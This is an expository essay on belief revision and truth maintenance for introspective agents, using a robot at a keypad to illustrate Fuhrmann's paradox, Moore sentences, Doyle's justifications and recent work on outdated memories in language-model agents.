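| 1 | Before | Neither p nor ¬p | The robot has no opinion about p |
| 2 | Before | ¬Bp | Negative introspection |
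| 3 | After | ¬Bp | Preservation, since p is consistent with the old beliefs |
| 4 | After | p | Success |
| 5 | After | Bp | Positive introspection |
| 6 | After | Bp and ¬Bp | Steps 3 and 5 |

The robot's beliefs are now contradictory even though p is consistent, which violates the consistency postulate. We know p is consistent because otherwise ¬p would be a logical truth, and the robot would have believed it at step 1. An agent that meets all these conditions therefore can't have any open questions.

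Fuhrmann (1989), in *Reflective Modalities and Theory Change*, proved this result and credited the underlying argument to a 1988 paper by Isaac Levi. He calls a sentence a "serious possibility" for an agent if the agent's beliefs do not rule it out, so "It is a serious possibility that the code is not C1" corresponds to ¬Bp. His main theorem uses the Levi identity and the rule that giving up something one does not believe changes nothing, which together imply preservation. He also gives a version with preservation and success that matches the table. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *DDL Unlimited*, assume that the agent believes ¬Bp at the start, so they do not need negative introspection.

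Fuhrmann shows that the result doesn't require full introspection. One open question is enough, provided the robot is right about its own beliefs on that question before and after the message. The same argument works for any other operator that holds for exactly the sentences in the set, such as "this database contains the sentence that …". A database that lists its own gaps as ordinary entries, and protects those entries by preservation, has the same problem.

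A robot without positive introspection avoids the outright contradiction, because nothing adds Bp at step 5. But it still believes both that the code is C1 and that it does not believe this. This is the missed change from the keypad example, where the robot goes to ask for a code it already has.

Giving up step 1 would limit the theory to agents with an opinion about everything, so the dispute is about the other steps.

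### Keeping statements about belief out of the belief set

Fuhrmann reports that Levi responds by excluding such statements from the belief set. On Levi's view, "for all I know, the code might not be C1" has no truth value of its own. It expresses how the agent judges a possibility given what the agent accepts. These judgements belong in a separate, higher-order set, so preservation can apply to the original belief set without exception.

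With this approach, the robot at the keypad has two stores. The world store contains "the code is C1 or C2". A program reads it and writes "I do not believe that the code is C1" in the self store. When the technician gives the code, the robot revises the world store according to the AGM postulates, and the program then rewrites the self store. Step 3 in the table never happens, because preservation applies only to the world store, which does not contain ¬Bp.

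Fuhrmann calls the move "rather desperate". In his example, Xaver knows that Yvonne believes something, and so knows that its negation is not a serious possibility for her. Xaver tells her this and she believes him. She now has a belief about her own beliefs that she acquired through testimony, as she might acquire any other information. Similarly, a technician who has inspected the robot's memory could tell it, "You have no code for door 15."

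He also warns that Levi's reasoning may exclude too much from the belief set. The robot accepts "if the door is open, the alarm is off" exactly when adding "the door is open" to its beliefs would commit it to "the alarm is off". That sentence also reflects how the belief set would respond to an addition, yet nobody wants to exclude ordinary "if" sentences.

These objections show that the contradiction does not make two stores necessary, but two stores still work well for a builder, as long as the robot does not copy outside reports into the self store. A report such as "You have no code for door 15" should prompt the robot to check the world store, because a copied entry could stay in the self store after the code arrives.

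### Protecting only beliefs about the world

Lindström and Rabinowicz (1997), in *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic*, suggest keeping everything in one belief set and restricting preservation. Their *Weak Preservation* is:

If ¬p ∉ K, q ∈ K and q does not mention belief, then q ∈ K \* p

When the robot learns that the code is C1, this rule protects "the technician's name is Ana" but not "I do not believe that the code is C1". The rule does not specify what happens to unprotected sentences, so a routine that deleted every record of ignorance after every message would satisfy it, even though some of those records would still be true.

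The robot must therefore recompute the unprotected sentences from its revised beliefs about the world. For a fully introspective agent, this has only one possible result, because in Robert Moore's stable sets the sentences about the world determine all the others, including those about what the agent does and doesn't believe. After the technician's message, the recomputed set contains "I believe that the code is C1". It still contains "I do not know whether the door is open", because neither answer follows from the revised beliefs.

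In a real memory, a program does this recomputation at a particular time. *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada, 2019) similarly treats introspection as an action that changes an agent's knowledge. One of the paper's actions gives the agent positive introspection by changing which worlds it considers possible, while the set of worlds in the model stays the same. If the agent considers world v possible, and in v it would consider u possible, the action makes it consider u possible too.

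An action that updates a robot's beliefs about its own knowledge may not preserve what the robot knew about the world. Suppose the door is closed in every world the robot considers possible, but in one of those worlds it would consider an open door possible. The robot knows that the door is closed but doesn't know that it knows. If the action makes the robot consider an open door possible, it no longer knows that the door is closed. A routine that writes records about the robot's beliefs should therefore read its beliefs about the world but never change them.

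### Changing what the robot does with the message

The builder could instead have the robot delete "I do not believe that the code is C1" just before it stores the code. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this *cautious expansion*, in which the agent first gives up ¬Bp and then adds p.

They found two problems with their own proposal. First, the robot might also hold higher-level records, such as "I believe that I do not believe that the code is C1", which must be removed too. These disappear automatically if the robot is never mistaken about its own beliefs. Second, that assumption and the success postulate together prevent the robot from consistently accepting certain true messages, such as "the code is C1 and you do not believe it". They concluded that cautious expansion does not address the underlying problem.

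Fuhrmann's preferred solution is to give up the Levi identity and define revision by a single contraction:

K \* p = K ÷ ¬Bp

The agent learns p by giving up the belief "I do not believe p" (¬Bp). It must still have complete introspection after this contraction, so if it did not believe p, negative introspection would restore ¬Bp. It can therefore remove ¬Bp only by coming to believe p. This is formally neat but odd for a contraction, because it adds a belief, which AGM contraction never does.

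Fuhrmann's principle would also be dangerous in a robot. Suppose that a routine deletes "I do not believe that the code is C1" to save space. A robot that followed the principle would then be committed to the code being C1. Lindström and Rabinowicz hold instead that an agent that stops believing that it does not believe p should not start to believe p. They therefore reject negative introspection as a general requirement. They also reject positive introspection as a general requirement, since an agent may stop believing that it believes p while still believing p.

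Krister Segerberg, who developed the dynamic logic of belief in which Lindström and Rabinowicz work, proposed another definition in 2006. Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, describe and criticise it. Segerberg keeps the AGM operation \* but no longer takes it to represent learning p. An agent that learns p performs this revision:

K \* (p ∧ Bp)

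The robot at the keypad treats the technician's message as "the code is C1 and I believe that it is". This contradicts the robot's earlier belief that it does not believe the code is C1 (¬Bp), so the preservation postulate does not apply and the robot can drop ¬Bp.

A similar conflict can arise one level up. If the robot believes ¬BBp, and p ∧ Bp is consistent with its beliefs, preservation keeps ¬BBp when the robot learns p ∧ Bp. The robot then believes Bp and also believes that it does not believe Bp. Segerberg excludes this by choosing a logic in which ¬BBp and p ∧ Bp are inconsistent. For example, if positive introspection is a law, Bp implies BBp, so a robot that believes ¬BBp is also committed to ¬Bp, which contradicts p ∧ Bp.

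Enqvist and Olsson grant that this works for reflective agents but object that Segerberg gives no independent reason for the new definition. They see no reason why learning that it is raining should involve learning that one believes it is raining, since many agents routinely adopt beliefs without reflecting on them. Enqvist and Olsson also find Segerberg's choice surprising, because he and Rabinowicz had used a different method in 1994 for Fitch's paradox, a closely related argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is known. That method distinguishes the state in which an agent holds a belief from the state that the belief is about.

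A more practical objection is that a fully introspective robot believes ¬Bp for every p that it doesn't already believe. Under Segerberg's definition, anything new it learns therefore contradicts its beliefs, and preservation no longer protects any of them. When it learns the code, the postulates allow it to forget the technician's name. Fuhrmann's definition has the same weakness, because his replacement for preservation applies only if ¬Bp is not in K, which for this robot means that it already believed p. With either definition, the builder still has to add a rule that protects beliefs about the world.

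### Beliefs about the state before and the state after

Lindström and Rabinowicz's main proposal in *DDL Unlimited* starts with the question of what an introspective agent's beliefs are about. When a message tells the robot the code, the keypad stays the same but the robot changes, and the robot has beliefs about itself. It can then have beliefs about both its earlier state and its present one.

They therefore evaluate a belief with reference to two states, the one in which the agent holds it and the one it concerns. Here is what the robot believes after the technician speaks:

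| Question | About the state before the message | About the state after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code C1? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the robot believe that the code is C1? | No | Yes |

Preservation and success hold without restriction for the middle column. The robot keeps "I do not believe that the code is C1" as a true belief about its earlier state, and it need not believe the same about its present state.

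The drawback is that the theory determines only the middle column. A robot that is about to enter a code needs the right-hand column, so the builder has to supply what Lindström and Rabinowicz call *transfer principles*, which are rules for what carries over to that column. All beliefs about the world should carry over, since the message did not change the world. Beliefs about belief are harder, because only some of them should. In one example, someone who believes that they believe the earth is round should still believe this about themselves after hearing about the weather in Sweden. Other beliefs of this kind must not carry over, and Lindström and Rabinowicz left a general rule for future work.

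The missing rule can be simple for a robot that can recompute its introspective beliefs. The robot carries over its beliefs about the world and recomputes the rest, as under Weak Preservation. The two-state theory adds a way to keep the old record as history, as a dated entry does.

Enqvist and Olsson argue that two other logics solve the problem in essentially the same way. In Giacomo Bonanno's logic, each belief operator has a time index, so after the message at time 1 the robot believes ¬B₀p and B₁p, which do not conflict. Johan van Benthem's logic has no time indices. A message changes the plausibility ranking of the worlds, and the new ranking determines the agent's beliefs at each world. In this logic, Preservation holds for basic facts such as "the door is closed" but fails for "I do not believe p".

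Van Benthem's logic also shows where step 3 of the contradiction goes wrong. After the message, the robot considers most plausible the worlds that were previously the most plausible ones where p is true. It did not believe p in those worlds before the message, but the message changes what it believes, so it now believes p in them. Step 3 mistakenly concludes that the robot will believe ¬Bp, because it uses what the robot believed in those worlds before the message.

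To support their comparison, Enqvist and Olsson prove that van Benthem's logic can be translated into the two-state logic, and the two-state logic into Bonanno's, without losing any valid inference. They take the agreement as evidence that the distinction between before and after is a natural solution. The distinction is also easier to implement than Segerberg's definition, since most memories already store times.

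### True messages that the robot cannot go on believing

Restricting preservation does not remove every contradiction. Suppose the technician says, "The code is C1, and you do not believe that it is." This is a Moore sentence, and it is true when spoken. Lindström and Rabinowicz use a message of this form in *Belief Change for Introspective Agents* to derive a second contradiction that does not depend on preservation.

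Suppose the robot is told, truly, that the code is C1 and that it does not believe this. The success postulate requires the robot to believe the whole message, so it must believe both that the code is C1 and that it does not believe the code is C1. A consistent agent that is right about its own beliefs cannot believe both. But the message was true, and learning a truth should not make a consistent agent inconsistent. The robot can therefore satisfy all these conditions only if it already believes every truth.

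Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, explains what is wrong with such beliefs: the sentence is consistent, but it cannot be true if the agent believes it. He also asks how much introspection an agent needs to avoid every belief of this kind. Given consistent beliefs closed under logic, he shows that one principle is necessary and sufficient:

B¬Bp → ¬Bp

If an agent believes that it does not believe p, then it does not believe p. This requirement is useful to a builder because it is much weaker than full introspection. The robot does not need a record of every gap in its knowledge. It only has to make sure that the records it has are correct, for example by checking that its memory contains neither p nor anything that implies p whenever it contains "I do not believe p".

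The technician's message still contains useful information, so the robot should not reject it. The two-state theory lets the robot accept it by coming to believe that, *before the message*, the code was C1 and the robot did not believe this. Because the keypad has not changed, the robot infers that the code is still C1 and updates its records about itself.

This fails if the message instructs the agent to believe the Moore sentence about the state it will be in after the revision. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this *forward-looking* revision. Here a Moore sentence is a *blindspot*, which means that it can be true but the agent cannot believe it without inconsistency. A program ordered to believe "the code is C1 and I do not believe it" therefore has to reject the order.

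### Learning as the removal of worlds

*Dynamic epistemic logic* studies knowledge by changing the whole model when information arrives. Its simplest case is the truthful public announcement, for which Jan Plaza gave a logic in 1989. Everyone hears and accepts the announcement, and the worlds where it was false are removed from the model.

A robot considers only two worlds possible, one where the code is C1 and one where it is C2. The code is in fact C1. The technician announces, "The code is C1, and you do not know that it is."

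| World | The code is C1 | The robot knows this, before | The announcement, before | The announcement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (actual) | True | False | True | False |
| C2 | False | False | False | World removed |

The announcement is false in the C2 world, so the robot rules that world out. Only the C1 world remains, and there the robot knows the code. "You do not know that it is" is now false, which makes the whole announcement false. Logicians call an announcement *unsuccessful* if it is true when made and false afterwards. The technician told the truth, but a program that stores the sentence word for word as a present fact stores something false.

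An announcement can be unsuccessful even if it is only about ignorance. In a version of McCarthy's puzzle with two wise men, both have white spots, each sees the other's spot, and they know that at least one spot is white. The king announces, "Neither of you knows the colour of his own spot." If one spot were black, the man who saw it would know that his own was white. The announcement therefore rules out both worlds with a black spot, and each man now knows his colour. Similarly, if two robots share status reports, the report "neither robot knows the answer" could be out of date as soon as both have read it.

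### Which sentences survive every truthful announcement

An announcement of this kind only removes worlds. It does not change the facts in the worlds that remain. This makes it possible to determine which sentences, once true, stay true whatever anyone truthfully announces:

1. Basic facts and their negations survive. If the door is closed in the actual world, an announcement does not open it.
2. "And" and "or" sentences survive if they consist of sentences that survive.
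3. "The robot knows φ" survives if φ does. The robot knows φ because φ is true in every world it considers possible. Afterwards it considers the same worlds possible or fewer, and φ is still true in each of them.
4. "The robot does not know φ" has no such protection. It is true because φ is false in some world that the robot considers possible, and an announcement can remove that world.

"The robot knows whether the door is open" remains true as the robot learns new facts, because it means that the robot either knows that the door is open or knows that it is not. "The robot does not know whether the door is open" can stop being true as soon as somebody truthfully tells the robot the answer. "The technician knows that the robot does not know the code" can also stop being true, because it contains a claim of ignorance.

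The rule that claims of knowledge survive and claims of ignorance do not has exceptions. "The robot knows the code or it does not" mentions ignorance but survives because it is always true. A claim of ignorance can also survive its own announcement. If the technician tells the robot only "you do not know whether the code is C1", the statement is true in both the C1 and the C2 world, so the robot can rule out neither and still does not know the code.

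The result also depends on the announcements being true and the world staying the same. If somebody resets the keypad, the robot can also lose its knowledge of the code. Beliefs are less secure than knowledge, since "I believe that the door is closed" can stop being true when the robot learns that the door is open. But even when the announcements are true and the world stays the same, a record such as "I do not know the code" can still become false.

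### What a revision routine may protect

A rule of minimal change may protect beliefs about the world, but it must not protect records of not knowing. Suppose the robot believes that the code is C1 or C2, has no opinion about the door, and learns that the code is C1. A suitable routine treats its entries like this:

| Entry | After the message | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is C1 or C2" | Stays | It is about the world and consistent with the message. |
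| "I do not know the code" | Goes | The revised beliefs settle the code. |
| "I do not know whether the door is open" | Stays | The robot has checked that its revised beliefs still leave this open. |
| "At nine o'clock I did not know the code" | Stays | It is about an earlier state. |
| "If I learned that the door is open, I still would not know the code" | Goes | The robot would now know the code in that case too. |

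The last entry is a conditional about how the robot would respond to new information. Gärdenfors showed in 1986 that such conditionals also conflict with preservation if they are in the belief set, which is why Lindström and Rabinowicz compare them with beliefs about belief. New information can change what the robot would conclude from a later message, even if it contradicts nothing the robot believes, so the robot should recompute entries of this kind too.

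Weak Preservation can still require the robot to keep beliefs it should drop. Suppose the builder has included the rule "if I do not know the code for a door, assume that I am not allowed through". Before the message, the robot used this rule to conclude that it was not allowed through this door. That conclusion is about the world and is consistent with the code being C1, so Weak Preservation requires the robot to keep it. The robot now knows the code but still believes that it is not allowed through, although its only reason for believing this was that it did not know the code. As with the faulty camera, the robot would need a record of its reasons to see that it should drop this belief.

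## Recording reasons so that beliefs fall with their support

A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief. If the robot concludes that it is not allowed through a door because it does not know the code, the system stores that reason with the conclusion, so it withdraws the conclusion when the robot learns the code. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the name to a master's thesis that Jon Doyle wrote at MIT in 1978. Doyle designed an independent module that maintains the beliefs of a larger problem-solving program, and published it in 1979.

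### In-lists and out-lists

The module stores *nodes* and *justifications*. A node stands for anything the larger program may hold, such as a belief, a plan or a rule. Each node is either *in*, meaning the program currently holds it, or *out*, meaning it does not. A belief that is out is not necessarily false. "The door is open" and "the door is closed" can both be out if the robot has no recorded support for either.

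Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a justification as a triple (I, O, c). I is the in-list, O is the out-list and c is the conclusion. If every node in the in-list is in and every node in the out-list is out, then c must be in. Suppose the robot's camera has reported a closed door, and the robot has these justifications:

| In-list | Out-list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
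| The camera reported "closed" | The camera is faulty | The door is closed |
| The code is C1 | (empty) | The code is known |
| The code is C2 | (empty) | The code is known |
| The door is closed | The code is known | Ring the bell |
| (empty) | The code is known | "I do not know the code" |

The camera's report is a premise, a node whose justification has two empty lists. The module uses these entries to determine which nodes are in. The last two rows of the next table are alternatives, and each starts from the first row.

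| Situation | The door is closed | The code is known | "I do not know the code" | Ring the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | In | Out | In | In |
| The technician says that the code is C1 | In | In | Out | Out |
| The technician says that the camera is faulty | Out | Out | In | Out |

When the code arrives, the plan to ring the bell goes out because "the code is known" is on its out-list. The record of ignorance goes out for the same reason, so the robot does not ask for a code it already has. Recording reasons also handles the faulty camera, which the AGM postulates handled badly. When the camera is found to be faulty, "the door is closed" loses its only support and goes out, and so does the plan that depends on it.

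The module keeps a justification even while its conclusion is out. If somebody resets the keypad and the robot withdraws "the code is C1", then "the code is known" goes out and the module restores the plan to ring the bell without any new planning.

A builder who stores undated records of ignorance needs a guarantee that whatever adds the answer also removes the record. The fifth justification in the table provides this for every process that writes through the module. But it covers only conclusions the robot has drawn, so "the code is known" stays out until some program combines the old maintenance log with the map.

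### Three kinds of loop

A labelling is acceptable if it meets two conditions. First, if a justification's lists fit the labelling, its conclusion must be in. Second, every node that is in must be supported by a noncircular argument that starts from premises or from absences. Some sets of justifications allow no acceptable labelling, and others allow several.

| Justifications | Acceptable labellings |
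|---|---|
| A, unless A | None |
| A, unless B; and B, unless A | Two: only A is in, or only B is in |
| A, because of B; and B, because of A | One: both are out |

In Doyle's notation, "A, unless A" is ({}, {A}, A). His paper prints the example with A on the in-list as well, but that justification could never apply, so it would allow only one labelling, with A out. The mistaken factory-setting rule has the form "A, unless A", so a program following it keeps adding C1 and withdrawing it.

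Longer loops of the same kind are harder to spot. Suppose three people have each written one sensible fallback rule for the robot:

- Ring the bell, unless you are going to ask the technician.
- Ask the technician, unless you are going to try both codes.
- Try both codes, unless you are going to ring the bell.

If the robot is going to ring the bell, it won't try both codes. It should then ask the technician, which means it should not ring the bell. Assuming that it won't ring the bell leads to a contradiction in the same way. A program that relabels nodes until every justification fits will never finish. If the builder cuts it off after a second, the robot's plan depends on where in the cycle the program stopped, and the plan may change spuriously after the next message, whatever it contains. A loop with an odd number of "unless" links always causes this problem if no other justification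 settles one of its nodes, so the program should check for such loops whenever somebody adds a rule.

With only two rules, "ring the bell, unless you are going to ask the technician" and "ask the technician, unless you are going to ring the bell", the robot has two coherent plans and no reason to prefer either. Its beliefs are stable only if the program keeps its current plan. Doyle intended his module to do this by choosing, after each change, a labelling as close as possible to the current one. But the closest labelling is hard to compute quickly, and he says the module only approximates it. So an unrelated message could in principle switch the robot from ringing the bell to asking the technician. A restart can cause the same switch if the program recomputes its labels from the justifications alone. Saving the labels too prevents the switch after a restart but not after an unrelated message.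 Deleting one of the "unless" clauses prevents it in both cases, because only one plan is then acceptable.

Even when the program works as intended, a loop of this kind makes the robot's plan depend on its history. Suppose the robot plans to ring the bell, the bell breaks for a minute, and the robot decides to ask the technician instead. Once the bell works again, the robot's justifications are the same as before it broke and both plans are acceptable, but the robot keeps the new one. The builder probably wants this, since a robot halfway to reception should not turn round, but it means that nobody can predict the plan from the justifications alone.

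Mutual support does the least harm. Suppose the map file lists C1 because a program copied it from the robot's memory, and the robot believes C1 because the map file lists it. Both nodes are out because neither has an argument that rests on anything outside the pair. Autoepistemic logic allowed a belief to support itself in this way, so a copying fault could become permanent.

### Contradictions among the nodes

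The module has no access to what its nodes mean, so it will label both "the door is open" and "the door is closed" as *in* if each has support. Doyle complains that many descriptions wrongly credit such systems with keeping beliefs consistent. The larger program must declare which combinations of nodes are contradictory. When such a combination occurs, a separate procedure, *dependency-directed backtracking*, looks for a belief to give up.

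Suppose the robot believes that the door is closed because the camera shows it closed, unless the camera is faulty. It also believes that the door is open because a technician reported it open, unless the technician is mistaken. The backtracker follows the justifications from this contradiction back to two assumptions, "the camera is not faulty" and "the technician is not mistaken". It picks one to reject, say the first, and adds a justification that brings "the camera is faulty" in. "The door is closed" then goes out. The new justification rests on the technician's report, so if the technician withdraws the report, "the camera is faulty" goes out and the robot again believes that the door is closed.

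The recorded reasons narrow the choice to distrusting the camera or distrusting the technician. To choose between them, the builder still needs some ordering of sources, like the plausibility rankings in the AGM theory.

The backtracker never removes a premise. If a builder enters "the door is closed" as a premise whenever the camera reports it, and "the door is open" as a premise whenever a person reports it, then when the reports conflict, the backtracker finds no assumption to defeat and leaves the contradiction in place. The builder should therefore enter the premise "the camera reported 'closed'", which remains true even if the camera was wrong.

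Doyle's module holds one labelling at a time, so a robot that wants to compare "suppose the camera is faulty" with "suppose the technician is mistaken" has to relabel its nodes for each. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system (1986) avoids this by storing with every node the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. "The door is closed" might have two sets, {the camera works} and {the guard's report is right}. The robot holds a node under given assumptions if those assumptions include one of the node's sets, so it can tell immediately that "the door is closed" still holds if the camera is faulty. The system also lists combinations that lead to a contradiction, such as {the camera works, the technician is right}, and discards every larger set that contains one. Because n assumptions have 2ⁿ subsets, the lists can become very long. In its basic form the system has no out-lists,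 so to plan on the basis of not knowing the code, the robot has to check separately that its current assumptions include none of the sets stored with "the code is known".

### Should a belief go when its reason goes?

Truth maintenance follows what philosophers call the *foundations theory*, on which an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the rival *coherence theory*, a belief's origin does not matter, and the agent keeps a belief that fits with its others until it has a reason to drop it. AGM is a coherence theory, which is why it let the robot keep "the door is closed" after the news about the camera. The main defenders of coherence in this dispute are the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), and Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of AGM. Gärdenfors's essay *The dynamics of belief systems* (2011, first published in 1990) compares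 the two theories, and Doyle's 1992 paper replies to him and Harman.

Part of their case rests on experiments suggesting that people seldom remember why they believe something, and often keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited. The online guide *Belief Perseverance* describes one such experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975). Participants read suicide notes and tried to tell which were real. Regardless of their answers, the experimenters told a third of them that they had done well, a third that they had done averagely and a third that they had done badly. Afterwards the experimenters admitted that they had made up the scores. Participants who had been told they did well still rated their own ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

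Harman concludes that people do not keep track of which beliefs support which, so they cannot tell which beliefs lose their support when evidence is discredited. The experiment is decent but not conclusive evidence for that. A participant might distrust the second announcement because it came from someone who had just admitted lying. Or the score might have prompted her to think of an explanation, such as that she is good at reading people, and she might have kept believing it after the score was discredited. A truth maintenance system would retract that explanation too if the score was its only support.

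The experiment is much weaker evidence that people *ought* to reason this way. Harman argues for that separately. He holds that someone who fully accepts a claim may keep accepting it unless they have a special reason not to. Most adults cannot say where they learned that whales are mammals, and it would be absurd to require them to stop believing it.

Gärdenfors also argues that keeping track of the source of every belief takes a lot of memory and computation, and that the record is rarely needed because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He adds that a coherence theory can recover most reasons from the entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. In his example, an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, the ordering can reflect this, so that an agent who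 stops believing it is raining also stops believing that Oscar is wearing his hat.

A plausibility ranking can do the same for the faulty camera, provided that "the camera works" is among the robot's beliefs:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Camera works, door closed | 0 |
| Camera faulty, door closed | 1 |
| Camera faulty, door open | 1 |
| Camera works, door open | 2 |

The robot first believes that the camera works and the door is closed. The news that the camera is faulty contradicts the first belief, so the preservation postulate does not apply. The two worlds with a faulty camera have the same rank, so the robot no longer has an opinion about the door. Gärdenfors is therefore right that a theory without recorded reasons can give the right answer, but someone must first have ranked the worlds correctly.

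### Doyle's reply

Doyle grants that people do not reason like his module, but denies that this matters to someone building a program, who wants it to work well. People might even prefer a program that does better than they do at something they find hard.

On conservatism, he points out that a foundations theory can include Harman's principle as a reason. For any belief A, the builder can add this justification:

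({}, {"A has been directly challenged"}, A)

With this justification, the module holds A unless somebody has challenged it. If every belief gets such a justification, the module behaves as a coherence theory requires. Adding it to only some entries is more useful. The robot can safely keep "The technician's name is Ana" after forgetting who introduced her. But it should keep "I am not allowed through" only while the reasons for it hold. The same applies to "I do not know the code", because the robot can work out the code from a maintenance log without anybody challenging the stored belief.

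Doyle found no calculation behind Gärdenfors's claim about the computation required, so he supplied one. If no justification has an out-list, the time needed to update the labels grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs the justifications mention, and is usually much less. With out-lists, the worst-case time is exponential. Revision by an entrenchment ordering also takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the ordering never changes. For the ordering to carry the same information as the reasons, it has to change whenever the reasons do, and updating it must then take about as much computation as updating them.

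Gärdenfors's remark that people seldom withdraw justifications also applies least well to records of ignorance. A record such as "I do not know X" is justified by the absence of an answer, and a robot that regularly asks questions will often lose that justification by getting the answer.

Reasons are hard to recover from an ordering when a belief has two sources. Suppose the camera and a guard both reported that the door is closed. Gärdenfors considered a definition due to Wolfgang Spohn, on which A is a reason for B if an agent that gives up A also gives up B. If the robot gives up the camera's report, it still has the guard's, so it keeps its belief about the door. By this definition, the camera's report was never a reason for the belief, and neither was the guard's. A system that records justifications lists two for the belief and drops it only when both have failed. Doyle doubts that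 a better definition of the same sort can be found, since adding one more source can rearrange the ordering in complicated ways.

Both men left open whether one theory mathematically includes the other. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to settle this with a proof that the two are equivalent. That kind of equivalence concerns what each theory can express, so it doesn't show which is easier for a builder to maintain. On that question, Doyle's argument seems stronger. When the robot infers that it should ring the bell, the program already has the premises and can store them in one line, whereas working out how the inference should change a ranking of every possible world is a research problem.

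A program can record reasons without acting on them every time. Later systems by Doyle and his colleagues consulted the reasons only when convenient. A robot short on time can keep a belief without checking its support and run the check when it next has time, but only if it stored the reasons.

### Outdated memories in language-model agents

Programs built around a large language model usually keep their long-term memory outside the model, as notes or structured entries. Another program searches these and puts a selection into the model's input. An entry may be something the user said, or something the model concluded from it months ago, and many systems store both without linking them. Almeida and Casals expect the belief revision algorithms of the 1970s and 1980s to hold useful lessons for builders of real agents, and researchers working on agent memory have recently run into the problem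 those algorithms addressed.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant stops relying on a memory when a later remark makes it invalid without contradicting it outright. In one example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later he says that he broke his leg playing basketball. He never mentions cycling again, but an assistant that now plans his commute should not suggest cycling. The test has 400 such scenarios, drafted by a language model and reviewed by human experts. The two remarks sit in a long record of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

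Each scenario comes with three queries, which makes 1,200 in all:

| What the query tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises that the old belief no longer holds | "Does the user still commute by cycling?" |
| Whether it rejects a request that assumes the old belief | A request for a maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day" |
| Whether it acts on the new situation unprompted | "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" |

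The best model answered 55.2% of the queries correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both now have successors, so the figure may not hold for the newest models. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers 95.8% of the time.

Chao and colleagues found that systems often retrieved the new evidence and then failed to use it. The design of the queries suggests why. A direct question about cycling mentions the old belief, so the model only has to compare it with what came later. A request for a commute plan mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg, so the model has to make the connection to the injury itself. A search for entries similar to "commute" is also more likely to return the one about cycling than the one about the basketball accident. A request that assumes the user still cycles is even harder, because it pushes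 the model towards the old belief. A correct answer to the direct question therefore shows that the model can draw the inference when prompted, but it doesn't change the stored entry, which still reads as a present fact the next time a program retrieves it.

The scenarios also raise the question of what to do with the old memory. A broken leg heals, so the assistant should suspend the cycling plan but keep the fact that the user likes to cycle. An out-list handles this well, because "suggest the bicycle" then depends on the assistant believing "he cycles to work" and not believing "he is injured". In another scenario, the user says he lives in Portland and later mentions that the dry heat drove a scorpion into his boot. The expected answer is that he no longer lives there. But he could be on holiday, so a careful assistant might reasonably mark the entry as doubtful and ask.

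### What an obsolete entry does to the answer

If models reliably preferred newer entries, a builder could leave old ones in memory. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements and telling the models that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, they prepared two sets of four statements. One set had the current answer and three unrelated statements. The other was the same, except that the obsolete answer replaced one of the unrelated statements.

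With the first set, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete one reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where an answer went from right to wrong, the model gave the obsolete value, even though the correction was also present.

With a memory of 455 statements, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though that text always included the newest statement.

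Both models are small and come from one family. The test facts are also invented, and the obsolete statement often agrees with what a model learned in training. In one case the older entry correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. Some of the effect may therefore come from the models' general knowledge, as Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, a program should keep superseded entries for the record but mark them as inactive, or "out" in Doyle's terms, and exclude them from the model's input unless the question is about the past.

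### Finding dependencies that nobody recorded

Marking the contradicted entry is not enough if other entries depended on it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has stored "the user is available on Friday afternoon" and concluded from it that a review at three o'clock is feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. If the assistant corrects only the entry about availability, it keeps the conclusion that the review is feasible and schedules the review.

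Doyle's module receives its justifications from the program that makes the inference. An assistant that learns from conversation often receives no justifications, so Wang and colleagues' system, StateGraph, tries to reconstruct them. It first looks for pairs of entries that might be connected, using clues such as a shared task, a shared time or words like "because". It then queries a language model on whether the conclusion in each pair would still hold if the premise were no longer valid and all the other evidence stayed the same.

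The question separates dependence from mere similarity. Two facts about the same meeting may have nothing to do with each other, while a meeting may depend on a flight with which it shares no vocabulary. If the conclusion would fail, the link is *strict*. If the premise contributes but the conclusion would not clearly fail without it, the link is *weak*. Otherwise there is no link. When a premise later fails, StateGraph applies these rules:

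| Link to the failed premise | Does other support survive? | What StateGraph does with the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Marks it as stale or as needing recomputation |
| Strict | Yes | Keeps it as current, on the other support |
| Weak | No | Marks it as uncertain or gives it less weight |
| Weak | Yes | Keeps it as current |
| None | Not checked | Leaves it alone |

If a pending action has lost its precondition, the system blocks it or plans again.

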